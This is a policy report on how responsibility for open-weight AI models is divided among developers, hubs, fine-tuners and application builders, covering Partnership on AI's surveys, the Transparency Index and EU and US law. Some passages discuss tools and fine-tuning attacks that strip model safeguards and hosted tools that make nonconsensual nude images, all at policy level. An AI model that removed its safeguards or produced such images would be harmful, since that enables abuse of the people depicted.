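Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, said that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". A model that won't refuse is useful to people who test their own systems for security flaws. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that handing the result to everyone was different. His point is stronger for capable models. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 exploited known flaws in web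 browsers in 12% of attempts, and that without its safeguards it complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

### Tools that run on Hugging Face's servers

Hugging Face has much more control over its Spaces, which are tools people use online without downloading a model. PAI's scheme typically divides responsibility for a Space between the person who builds it, who counts as an application builder and should add safeguards, and Hugging Face, which runs it and should monitor how people use it.

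*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests of image-editing Spaces by the European non-profit AI Forensics. It asked each of the nine most popular tools, in six plain words, to make a woman topless, and seven did. Only 3% of all the tools it audited had any moderation. AI Forensics also found that 73% of requests were sexual, according to *73 % des requêtes sont à caractère sexuel*. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service.

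*Beyond Release*, a paper led by Hugging Face researchers, had described most of this problem a year earlier (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). It explained that an easy interface lets people with little technical skill make harmful material, such as nonconsensual sexual images. Casual abuse is therefore easiest on hosted tools, but a hub can also do the most about it there because it can monitor what it runs.

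### Whether hubs should check models first

The hubs' best argument against checking every upload is the number of uploads. Hugging Face had about 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues wrote their paper and 1.86 million in a study published later in 2025, so it was adding well over a thousand a day. Many are small revisions of earlier models, and hobbyists would probably wait longest if a reviewer had to approve each revision.

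Srikumar and colleagues warn that such reviews could also turn a neutral platform into a publisher. A hub that vouches for everything it hosts has a reason to reject anything doubtful, including research on how safeguards fail. A hub also can't tell what a file of weights will do just by looking at it, whereas a moderator can usually recognise an abusive image.

Critics reply that hubs are not as neutral as this suggests. AI Forensics described Spaces as a frictionless route to nonconsensual sexual images, and Hugging Face supplies the servers that run Spaces, so it does more than store files. Hawkins and colleagues propose that hubs require evidence of consent before anyone uploads a model of a real person, and that they ban people who break the rules. They do not ask hubs to review every upload. Civitai seems to accept the principle, since it said during its ban on models of real people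 that it was working on ways to verify consent and might one day allow them again.

The critics are more persuasive about hosted tools and models that advertise a forbidden purpose, because a hub can find both without examining everything it hosts. The hubs are right that a general review before upload would cost too much for what it achieved. PAI's version, which covers only documentation and guidance, would achieve especially little. AI Forensics learned more by sending each tool a single request. Hugging Face could run similar tests on its most popular Spaces every week, and since Nvidia bought the company, it would be hard to argue that it lacks the money.

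PAI limits its optional review to "models meeting specific criteria" and asks hubs to publish the checklist they use, but it leaves the criteria to the hubs. Two sensible criteria would be that a model depicts a real person or that its uploader says the safeguards have been removed.

### What fine-tuners pass on

Fine-tuners made nearly all the models in these disputes. PAI expects them mainly to support other actors' measures, for example by passing on guidance to the people who use their models. Some licences, such as Google's older Gemma terms, also require them to pass on the original restrictions.

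Researchers can check how often this happens because each Hugging Face model has a record with fields for its licence, parent model and training data, as *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) explains. Uploaders supply this information, so its accuracy depends on their honesty and care.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to build family trees from 1.86 million models. They could compare a derivative's licence with its parent's in 320,065 cases, and the two differed in 15% of them. Most changes reduced the restrictions. Gemma's licence, for instance, most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers care more about openness than about the risk that someone will enforce a licence.

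The 15% figure could be misleadingly low or high. More than 60% of the licences on Hugging Face are permissive ones such as Apache 2.0, so many parent models had no use restrictions to lose, and the rate for restricted models may well be higher. But some changes hardly matter. One model in *Hidden Licensing Risks* is based on Llama 3.1 but labelled with the Llama 3 licence, which also restricts use, so the change looks more like a mistake than an attempt to avoid restrictions.

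More restrictions disappear when someone builds a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a project used a model, the project replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) examined licences written for machine learning, some of which forbid uses such as surveillance, and found that applications kept only 4.2% of them.

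A downstream project whose licence omits a model's use restrictions is not always in breach. A programmer may put an MIT licence on code that downloads Llama when it runs, without meaning to change Llama's own terms. The original restrictions may also still bind people who never see them. But someone who reads only the application's licence would conclude that any use is allowed, and this defeats the main purpose of a use-restricted licence, which is to guide people who are willing to follow rules.

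*Don't Trust the Label* concludes that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advises rights holders to add contracts or gated access. But gating doesn't enforce the license on derivatives either, because a fine-tuner with access to the original model can upload a derivative without a gate.

Derivative models also tend to have less documentation than their parents. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the page that describes a model and its limits, is on average about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30% of derivatives have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card can be enough if it links to a good one, but a hospital's programmer who reads only the derivative's card could easily miss a warning about drug doses in the parent's. The parent's card also cannot describe what further training changed, and readers often can't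 look up the data used, since only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list their training data there.

One of IBM's Granite language models had 146 derivatives, but only 18 came directly from IBM's version. The other 128 all descended from two fine-tuned models. If IBM found a serious fault and warned only the people who had used its own version, the developers of those 128 would hear about it only if the makers of the two fine-tuned models passed the warning on, and PAI gives them no primary duty to do so.

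Hugging Face could do much of this work for fine-tuners. It already records which model descends from which, so it could show the original licence and any safety warning on the page of every known descendant, even if the fine-tuner wrote little. *Don't Trust the Label* makes a similar proposal for licences, and Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype program that can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in software applications.

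Automatic warnings would miss derivatives whose makers leave the parent field blank. PAI could therefore have made naming the original model another primary duty of fine-tuners. A hobbyist can do this in one line, whereas a hub without that information has to compare weights to work out where a model came from.

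## PAI's own surveys of what developers disclose

PAI has twice checked what developers publish about their models after release. Pratt and Tanjaya covered twelve developers in a 2025 report and thirteen in a 2026 report. Neither survey rates hubs, fine-tuners or application builders, although PAI gives hubs and application builders as many primary duties after release as it gives developers.

### How the 2025 survey worked

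Pratt and Tanjaya looked for four practices: sharing information about how people use a model, supporting research on its effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing users' feedback. They divided these into 18 processes, such as publishing usage figures by country. For each process, they searched public documents for evidence that a developer had adopted it by November 2024. They then asked the developers to check the facts and add anything missing. Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI did not respond.

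The ratings apply to the field as a whole, not to individual companies. A process was rated "none" if none of the twelve developers had adopted it, "low" if one to three had, "medium" if four to six had, and "high" if seven or more had. Pratt and Tanjaya left one process, surveys of how people use models, unrated because developers may not be the ones to carry it out.

The survey tests only part of PAI's guidance, building mainly on the 2023 guideline on transparency reporting and the guidelines about effects on society. Pratt and Tanjaya left out decommissioning, partly to keep the work manageable. Several of the practices they looked for, such as regular reports on usage and violations, go beyond the minimum PAI set in 2023.

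The table matches the five post-release duties with the closest processes in the survey.

| Duty | What the survey looked for | Adoption in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching for incidents and policy violations | Medium |
| Incident reporting channels | A way for users to give feedback | High |
| Incident reporting channels | Reports of incidents to an outside body | None |
| Enforcement | Nothing | Not rated |
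| Decommissioning and incident response | An explanation of how the developer follows up feedback | Low |
| Transparency reporting | Usage statistics | Low |
| Transparency reporting | Summaries of incidents and violations | Low |

Of the 17 rated processes, 11 were "none" or "low" and only two were "high". One was offering a feedback channel, for which an email address or a thumbs-down button was enough. The other was committing money or staff to research on effects on society, but most of the examples are companies that signed voluntary commitments to the White House, and signing does not show that they spent anything.

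The "medium" ratings can be generous too. Summarising users' feedback received a "medium" rating, but most of the examples are public forums, where readers have to summarise the feedback themselves. Pratt and Tanjaya acknowledge that developers rarely publish their own summaries.

### What it found about open models

Seven of the twelve developers surveyed were included for an open model: the Allen Institute for AI, BigCode, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI. The written findings distinguish these seven from the other five, though the ratings do not. Pratt and Tanjaya found "low evidence" that anyone tracked how people used open models or shared what they learned. They also found little adoption of the post-release practices in PAI's July 2024 report, though the report had been out for only four months.

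Few usage figures existed, and they revealed little about what people were doing with the models. Meta reported that use of Llama through its main cloud partners more than doubled between May and July 2024, but this measures only growth and excludes everyone who runs Llama on their own machines. Hugging Face publishes download counts and shows some of the applications that use each model. Microsoft, Mistral, Stability AI and Google had stated that they did not share usage data with outsiders.

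The "medium" rating for monitoring probably makes open models look more closely monitored than they were. The survey included Microsoft for its open model Phi-3, but the monitoring Pratt and Tanjaya describe is on Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI's models. Their examples for Meta and IBM are filters that other companies can install. These filters are useful, but Meta doesn't find out about misuse when someone else's copy of Llama Guard blocks a request.

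BigCode, a research collaboration that develops the code-writing model StarCoder, did better at explaining what happens after someone gives feedback. Pratt and Tanjaya cite only BigCode and Google for doing this. A developer can explain it without seeing how people use its model, so releasing a model openly doesn't excuse leaving it out.

### The 2026 report

PAI published the second survey on 29 April 2026 (Partnership on AI, *Resource Library*). This time Pratt and Tanjaya used 19 processes and reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The developers included Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek for the first time and no longer included BigCode and Inflection (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). The Chinese companies were an important addition because the 2025 survey had covered only American and European models.

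Partnership on AI also changed its ratings. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* separates "practice leaders" from the rest of the field and rates each group's progress since 2025.

| Practice | Practice leaders | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Support research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
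| Share users' feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two answers because PAI's web page shows the ratings twice, once with "Limited" for the rest of the field and once with "Moderate". "Limited" seems more likely, since PAI's main finding is that the rest of the field often lags behind the leaders. But "Moderate" is still possible, because a company that published almost nothing in 2025 could make moderate progress and still be far behind.

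PAI concluded that guidance on reporting the impact of open models "faces significant implementation challenges that reduce actual reporting". PAI does not specify on the web page whose guidance it means or which developers struggled with it. The guidance could plausibly include PAI's own, in which case PAI was conceding that some of its advice is hard to follow.

The conclusion also includes a claim about cause that a review of public documents cannot easily support. A developer might publish no report because it cannot collect the data or because it would rather not. Pratt and Tanjaya acknowledged this in 2025, writing that low adoption could reflect either a lack of feasibility or a lack of will.

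PAI's other findings suggest that developers' willingness to disclose matters at least somewhat. PAI reports that developers who host their own services can study how people use them without compromising privacy. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all run services as well as publishing weights, so they could at least publish usage figures for their own servers and state clearly what the figures omit.

Partnership on AI also found that developers report child sexual abuse material, but nobody outside the companies knows how common other misuse is. Developers put more effort into collecting feedback on security risks than on broader safety problems. As a result, a developer may reward a researcher who finds a way to steal data from its chatbot, while someone the chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may struggle to get an answer.

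### Why developers report so little

Pratt and Tanjaya name five barriers: a lack of agreed norms, difficulty sharing data, poor incentives, missing infrastructure, and the decentralised use of open models.

Organisations also have no agreed norms for who should do what. Participants in PAI's discussions repeatedly described "finger-pointing", in which each organisation shifts the work and the blame to another. The companies involved with Stable Diffusion 1.5 behaved in much this way. PAI had published its own division of responsibility in July 2024, but several months later it had apparently not yet become the shared standard. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that developers of open models work with hubs and application builders to "determine realistic responsibilities" for monitoring, work that the July report was meant to begin.

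Sharing data is difficult even when everyone is willing. If a doctor reports that a medical assistant built on Llama recommended a dangerous dose, the software company has to confirm the mistake before reporting it to the fine-tuner or Meta. The conversation may contain a patient's details, which the company cannot legally share without consent, and its contracts with hospitals may forbid it to describe how they use the product. A hub might be a good place to collect these reports, but it often has no agreement with the companies that would send them.

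Companies also have reasons to withhold information. Usage figures could help a competitor, and a published list of incidents could help someone suing the company. Pratt and Tanjaya saw significant progress only where a practice served a developer's business, for example when user feedback helps train the next model.

AI lacks a central place to send and analyse incident reports. In the United States, the road safety agency samples police reports of crashes and uses them to work out which safety measures are worth their cost. AI's public incident databases, including one that PAI helped to found, rely on volunteers and press coverage. Pratt and Tanjaya wanted governments to design incident-monitoring systems by March 2026. In April 2026, PAI reported that the public still did not know how common serious incidents were.

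Open models make all of this harder because their developers lack logs, and nobody has agreed on a substitute. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that hubs and application builders publish what they can see, and that developers of highly capable open models explore whether digital fingerprints could help them trace use. They also call for more research on collecting information about open models. The *Resource Library* lists eight PAI publications between the 2026 report and early October, none with open models in its title.

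PAI overlooks this difference in *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment*, a blog post about the 2025 findings. It argues there that developers should lead because they have "unique visibility" into how their models behave in the real world. This is true of a company that runs its model as a service, but much less true of a developer of open weights.

The gaps in disclosure probably result more from incentives than from decentralisation, because developers could report several of the missing items, such as how they follow up complaints, without data from other people's computers.

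### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate check on PAI's results. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to the effects of a model's use. Unlike PAI's 2025 ratings, the Index gives every company its own score. IBM got 95, the highest in the Index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

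The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but much of the drop may come from changes to the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and the team made some of the others stricter. The group of companies scored also changed. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, but both companies were answering different questions from the year before.

Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Only seven companies agreed to prepare their own reports, down from 14. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also states that transparency declined in 2025, but it probably relies on the same Index, so it adds little independent support.

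For five of the companies, the Index examined an open-weight model. The table shows their results in the three groups of indicators closest to PAI's surveys.

| Developer and model | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 20% | 71% | 71% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
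| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 25% | 29% | 43% |

The usage indicators cover how much, where and for what purposes people use a model, and how long the company keeps their data. The impact indicators cover who uses the model and in which products. The monitoring indicators include rewards for finding flaws, protection for outside researchers, and disclosure of security and misuse incidents.

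Developers of open models scored higher overall than developers of closed ones, mainly because they disclosed more about training. That advantage disappears for use and monitoring. On average, the five open developers scored 20% on usage data and 40% on monitoring, while the eight closed developers scored about 28% and 45%. These gaps are small given how few companies were compared. The differences among the open developers are much larger, and the three whose models matter most, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, disclosed very little.

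IBM scored highly for usage data partly because it was open about what it didn't know. The Index also gives points to a company that admits it lacks some information and names who has it. Wan and colleagues note that IBM disclosed that it lacked information from the companies deploying its models about how much they used them and for what. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Any developer could make the same kind of disclosure, even if it had no idea where its weights had gone, so IBM's score does not prove that a developer can track open weights.

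The zeros for Alibaba and DeepSeek also need careful interpretation, since they mean only that the Index team found no sufficient disclosure. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the team prepared the reports for these two companies, while IBM, Meta and AI21 Labs prepared their own. Companies that took part could point to documents the team had missed or publish something new. However, the team had a Chinese speaker repeat the search and sent both Chinese companies their scores for comment. The standard was fairly high, since a feedback address received no credit without a summary of the main kinds of feedback.

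The Index and PAI's surveys both found that developers publish little about what happens after release. The findings are not fully independent, because Pratt and Tanjaya drew some of their evidence from reports that companies had written for the 2024 Index.

### Disclosure, conduct and causation

PAI was partly rating its own partners and funders. Five of the twelve developers in the 2025 survey had staff in the working group behind it: Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI. Contributors sent more than 100 comments on the draft, and PAI accepted the vast majority but kept control of the text. The results are unflattering enough that PAI can hardly have been protecting the industry as a whole. But PAI rated processes instead of companies, so no individual partner got a bad mark, and readers have to look in a separate spreadsheet to see what each company did.

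A more basic limit is that both PAI and the Index measure what companies publish, which may differ from what those companies do. A developer might investigate every complaint without mentioning it in public, or publish an excellent policy and ignore it. Pratt and Tanjaya could find no statement from Stability AI about monitoring, for example, although the company had committed to detecting and removing material that endangers children. They also did not assess quality, and they point out that two companies can both say they monitor for violations while one catches far more than the other.

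Outsiders can rarely check the reports that companies publish. Tech Policy Press' *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* describes this problem in social media companies' transparency reports and predicts it for AI reports too, unless the law requires audits or independent access. With open weights, outsiders can test the model themselves, but they still cannot see how many complaints the developer received or what it did about them.

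It is even harder to show that PAI's guidance caused anything. Pratt and Tanjaya took their first measurement in November 2024, 13 months after the guidance came out, and had no earlier survey to compare it with. Some of the practices they credit are older than the guidance. The first companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, three months before the guidance came out. In its blog post, PAI praises Meta for research on AI's carbon footprint that Meta's researchers had published in 2021.

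Other explanations fit the best performers better. PAI's leading example of usage reporting is Anthropic, which helped write the 2023 guidance but is not on PAI's 2025 partner list. The three highest scorers in the Index, including IBM, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know about a model's data and risks before they build on it because they take on some of the risk themselves.

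The Index team has better evidence of its influence. In 2024 it asked companies to fill in reports, and they made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures directly answered the team's request, and the team could check that the information had not been public before. This shows that the Index changed what companies disclosed, but not that it changed their practices, since a company that describes its security for the first time may have had the same security for years.

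PAI could collect similar evidence fairly easily by asking each partner which practices it had adopted or changed because of the guidance, when it did so, and what document or decision proves it. It could also put these questions to developers outside PAI and publish the answers with the respondents' names. Companies would have some reason to flatter PAI, but a dated change to a reporting channel or a withdrawal policy would be much harder to dismiss as flattery than a general statement of support.

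## What EU and US law requires of the same actors

PAI can only ask companies to act or disclose, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. California and New York have also passed laws about the largest models. The EU and state laws cover some of the nine tasks that nobody was responsible for in the Stable Diffusion case, such as judging how serious an incident is. Legislators did not write these laws to complete PAI's scheme.

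### Which developers the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act calls a developer a "provider", meaning an organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering weights for download counts as putting a model on the market, even if the company is outside the EU. Under this definition, Runway rather than Stability AI would probably have been the provider of Stable Diffusion 1.5, because Runway uploaded the model to its own page.

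The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably falls just short of that threshold. Its model card lists 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. That would be about 1.7 × 10²³ operations at full speed, but in practice chips run at perhaps a third to a half of that speed. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a model of this size as general-purpose.

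Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider of an open-source model does not need either kind of documentation or a representative if the model's weights are public and its licence lets people freely use, change and share it.

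Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss and Google for Gemma 4, should meet the licence condition. Llama's licence probably doesn't, because very large companies need separate permission from Meta. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that charging for commercial use also ends the exemption. The use-restricted licences that PAI recommends might fail too, if the Commission reads the free-use condition strictly. Following PAI's licensing advice would then add to a developer's paperwork.

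The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models are transparent by nature, which is only partly true. Anyone can inspect published weights, but they can't learn from them which faults the developer already knows about. A company building a medical assistant would most want to know about those faults.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By this estimate, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The model underlying DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, since it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Meta would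 therefore have the full set of duties for its model, while DeepSeek could use the exemption unless the Commission designated R1.

Both companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring these models into compliance, because they released them before August 2025. Developers of newer models, such as Kimi K3, do not get this extra time.

### Incidents and monitoring after release

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, protect them against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They can show compliance by following the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or by demonstrating that another method is adequate. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

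Signatories must monitor a model after release, even if its weights are public. The Code lists methods they should consider and can choose among, most of which don't require access to other people's computers. These include anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, rewards for finding flaws, watching public forums and software repositories, and collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. They are similar to the practices PAI recommends for open models.

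The reporting duty goes further than PAI's 2024 report, which dropped the earlier advice to notify regulators of critical incidents. Signatories to the Code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code allows five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report can be incomplete, since a developer has to report only what it knows. This matters for open-weight models because the developer may have little information beyond an email from a stranger.

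Signatories must also decide which levels of risk are unacceptable. If a model's risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, they must take measures such as changing the licence or withdrawing or recalling the model. Signatories therefore need something close to the withdrawal criteria that Meta's FAQ lacks. But these measures are as weak as PAI's for weights that people have already downloaded.

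The Code is more useful before release. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how the developer plans to distribute the model. A company that publishes weights therefore can't rely on a filter that users can switch off. PAI also asked for durable safeguards, but its guidance gives no regulator the power to request the test results.

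These requirements mainly concern catastrophes. Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code would do little to help someone if a small open model generated a false claim that they had committed a crime.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Commission adopted guidelines on these duties on 18 July 2025, as DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports. Under them, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model if its changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes this as an "indicative criterion", so it is not an absolute limit. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret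 the Act authoritatively.

Meditron, the medical version of Llama, shows how high the threshold is. Its makers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 48 billion tokens of mostly medical text, a heavy adaptation compared with most fine-tuning. The table uses the six-operations estimate.

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
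| One-third threshold | 667 billion | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Further training for Meditron | 48 billion | 2.0 × 10²² |

Training Meditron took 2.4% of the computing power used to train the original model. Its makers would have needed about 14 times as much text to become providers. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less training. The largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, which would be 0.015% of Llama 2's training.

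A fine-tuner often can't find out how much computing power the original developer used. In that case, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. If Meta had kept Llama 2's figures secret, Meditron would have reached 60% of the threshold instead of 7%. It seems unfair that a developer's secrecy can bring a fine-tuner closer to regulation.

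Even a fine-tuner above the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The EU therefore takes much the same position as PAI, which gave fine-tuners no primary duty after release. The case for this position is that a low threshold would burden thousands of hobbyists with paperwork, and that people who strip safeguards to commit crimes wouldn't file it anyway.

But computing power measures the work that went into a change, not the harm it might do. The 15-minute add-ons that imitate real people would use nowhere near a third of the computing power needed to train an image generator. A rule based on what someone changed, such as a duty to state that they had removed the safeguards, would be easy for hobbyists to follow, and hubs and application builders would at least know what they were getting.

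### The new bans on abusive images

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Among other changes, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026 and cover systems already on the market, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

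A provider breaks the ban if it intended the system to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse.

This seems to cover most of the Hugging Face tools that AI Forensics tested, which undressed a woman on a plain request, without any technical modification. Their developers would need to add safeguards or take them down.

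Downloadable image generators are harder to classify. The bans apply to AI systems, and a file of weights without software to run it may not be one. If a user has to retrain the generator to make abusive images, the original developer can argue that this is a significant modification, but a court may not consider a quickly trained add-on significant. Someone who uses such parts to build and distribute a tool for undressing people in photos would have no such defence, because the abuse is the tool's purpose.

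The amendment also requires the provider to take corrective measures after release when people get around the safeguards. These measures must be reasonable given the provider's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". The regulation doesn't specify what is reasonable for open weights, but a developer could publish a corrected version, stop offering the old one and ask hubs to do the same. If this rule had applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5, Runway would have found it harder to leave the model up for eight months after the Stanford study.

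The bans apply to providers and to those who use a system to make the material, and give hubs no separate role. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content, to decide on reports in a timely way and to give reasons when they remove something. These duties match PAI's moderation measure fairly well, but the Act sets no deadline in days. Hubs could also dispute whether a model file is itself illegal content, and a version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards probably isn't.

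### Application builders have to wait

The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of medical devices. Providers of these systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its draft guidance. PAI would class many of these providers as application builders.

The July amendment postponed most of the high-risk rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as medical devices. These include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably have little effect until they apply. If an AI medical assistant recommended a dangerous drug dose now, its maker might have to report this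 under medical device law, but not yet under the AI Act.

One of the postponed rules could greatly improve communication along the value chain. A company that builds a high-risk system will need a written agreement with the supplier of its AI model, covering the information and help the company needs. The law exempts free open-source components but explicitly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. Read literally, the rule would require Meta to have an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on Llama. Meta might try to comply by adding a few paragraphs to its licence, which could meet the legal requirement but might not help a company that needs an answer.

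### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission can demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

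The AI Office also opened three channels for complaints (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). One is open to anyone, one is for whistleblowers, and one lets companies that build on a model complain that its developer hasn't met its duties, for example on documentation. A company that built on gpt-oss, whose usage policy lists no address for complaints, can now complain to the Office. But the Office can only act on a breach of the Act, and a developer that qualifies for the open-source exemption has few duties under it.

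In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised this publicly in connection with specific incidents. Those incidents involved OpenAI's agents, which run on servers OpenAI controls, so a recall would be much easier than for an open-weight model.

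National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance. The delay matters most for small application builders and people who make nudity tools, because the AI Office mostly does not supervise them.

### California, New York and federal guidance

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with more than $500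 million in annual revenue.

The threshold excludes most of the open models in this report's earlier cases. Even the largest version of Llama 3.1 used less than half that much computing power. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss lists 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips for the larger model, which is less than a tenth of the threshold even if the chips ran at full speed. OpenAI must report incidents involving its largest closed models, but apparently not those involving gpt-oss. A fine-tuner is covered only if it used as much computing power as the threshold itself.

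The law's definition of an incident also fits open weights poorly. One type of incident is unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but little would count as unauthorised once a developer has given everyone permission to download and change the weights. The type most relevant to open models is harm from a catastrophic risk, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition does not cover deepfakes or false accusations.

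SB 53 makes one of PAI's easier requests compulsory. When a covered developer releases a new frontier model, whether or not the release is open, it must publish a way for people to contact it, the model's intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. It requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred but, like California's law, assigns no duties to hubs.

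The federal Take It Down Act binds some hubs. Since May 2026, platforms for user-generated content have had 48 hours to remove a nonconsensual intimate image, including an AI-generated one, after a valid request from the person depicted. PAI's report lacks firm deadlines of this kind. But the law applies to images, so a hub would have to delete a picture but could keep offering the model that made it.

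The federal guidance closest to PAI's is NIST's AI 800-1, a draft on managing the misuse of foundation models. Like PAI's report, it is voluntary. One of its objectives is for developers to collect and respond to information about misuse after release. The second draft, from January 2025, also addresses other actors in the supply chain.

### Whether PAI influenced the official texts

On 26 November 2024, soon after the first draft of the EU's Code came out, Partnership on AI advised the drafters to be ready to revise the guidance, tailor it to the type of model and release, and extend it beyond developers to fine-tuners, hubs and application builders. Its checklist for open models, published at the same time, lists the Code among the frameworks it was meant to inform.

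The EU partly did the second, in that the Act treats open models differently from closed ones, but legislators had settled this before PAI wrote its guidance. The Code also lists initially withholding the weights as one way to stage a release, much as PAI suggests for Frontier models.

The Code did not follow the third piece of advice, which was the most important for open weights. It could hardly have done so, because its purpose is to spell out duties that the Act places on providers of general-purpose models. The EU would have had to change the law to give hubs a duty. When it did change the law in 2026, it left hubs out of the new bans.

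None of the binding rules divides actors into PAI's four categories. Neither the Code's measures on monitoring and withdrawal nor the Commission's FAQ mentions PAI. The Code and PAI's guidance share some monitoring methods, but this is weak evidence of influence, since reading forums and opening a reporting channel are obvious steps for a developer without usage logs. PAI may have had some influence in meetings, but the texts don't show it.

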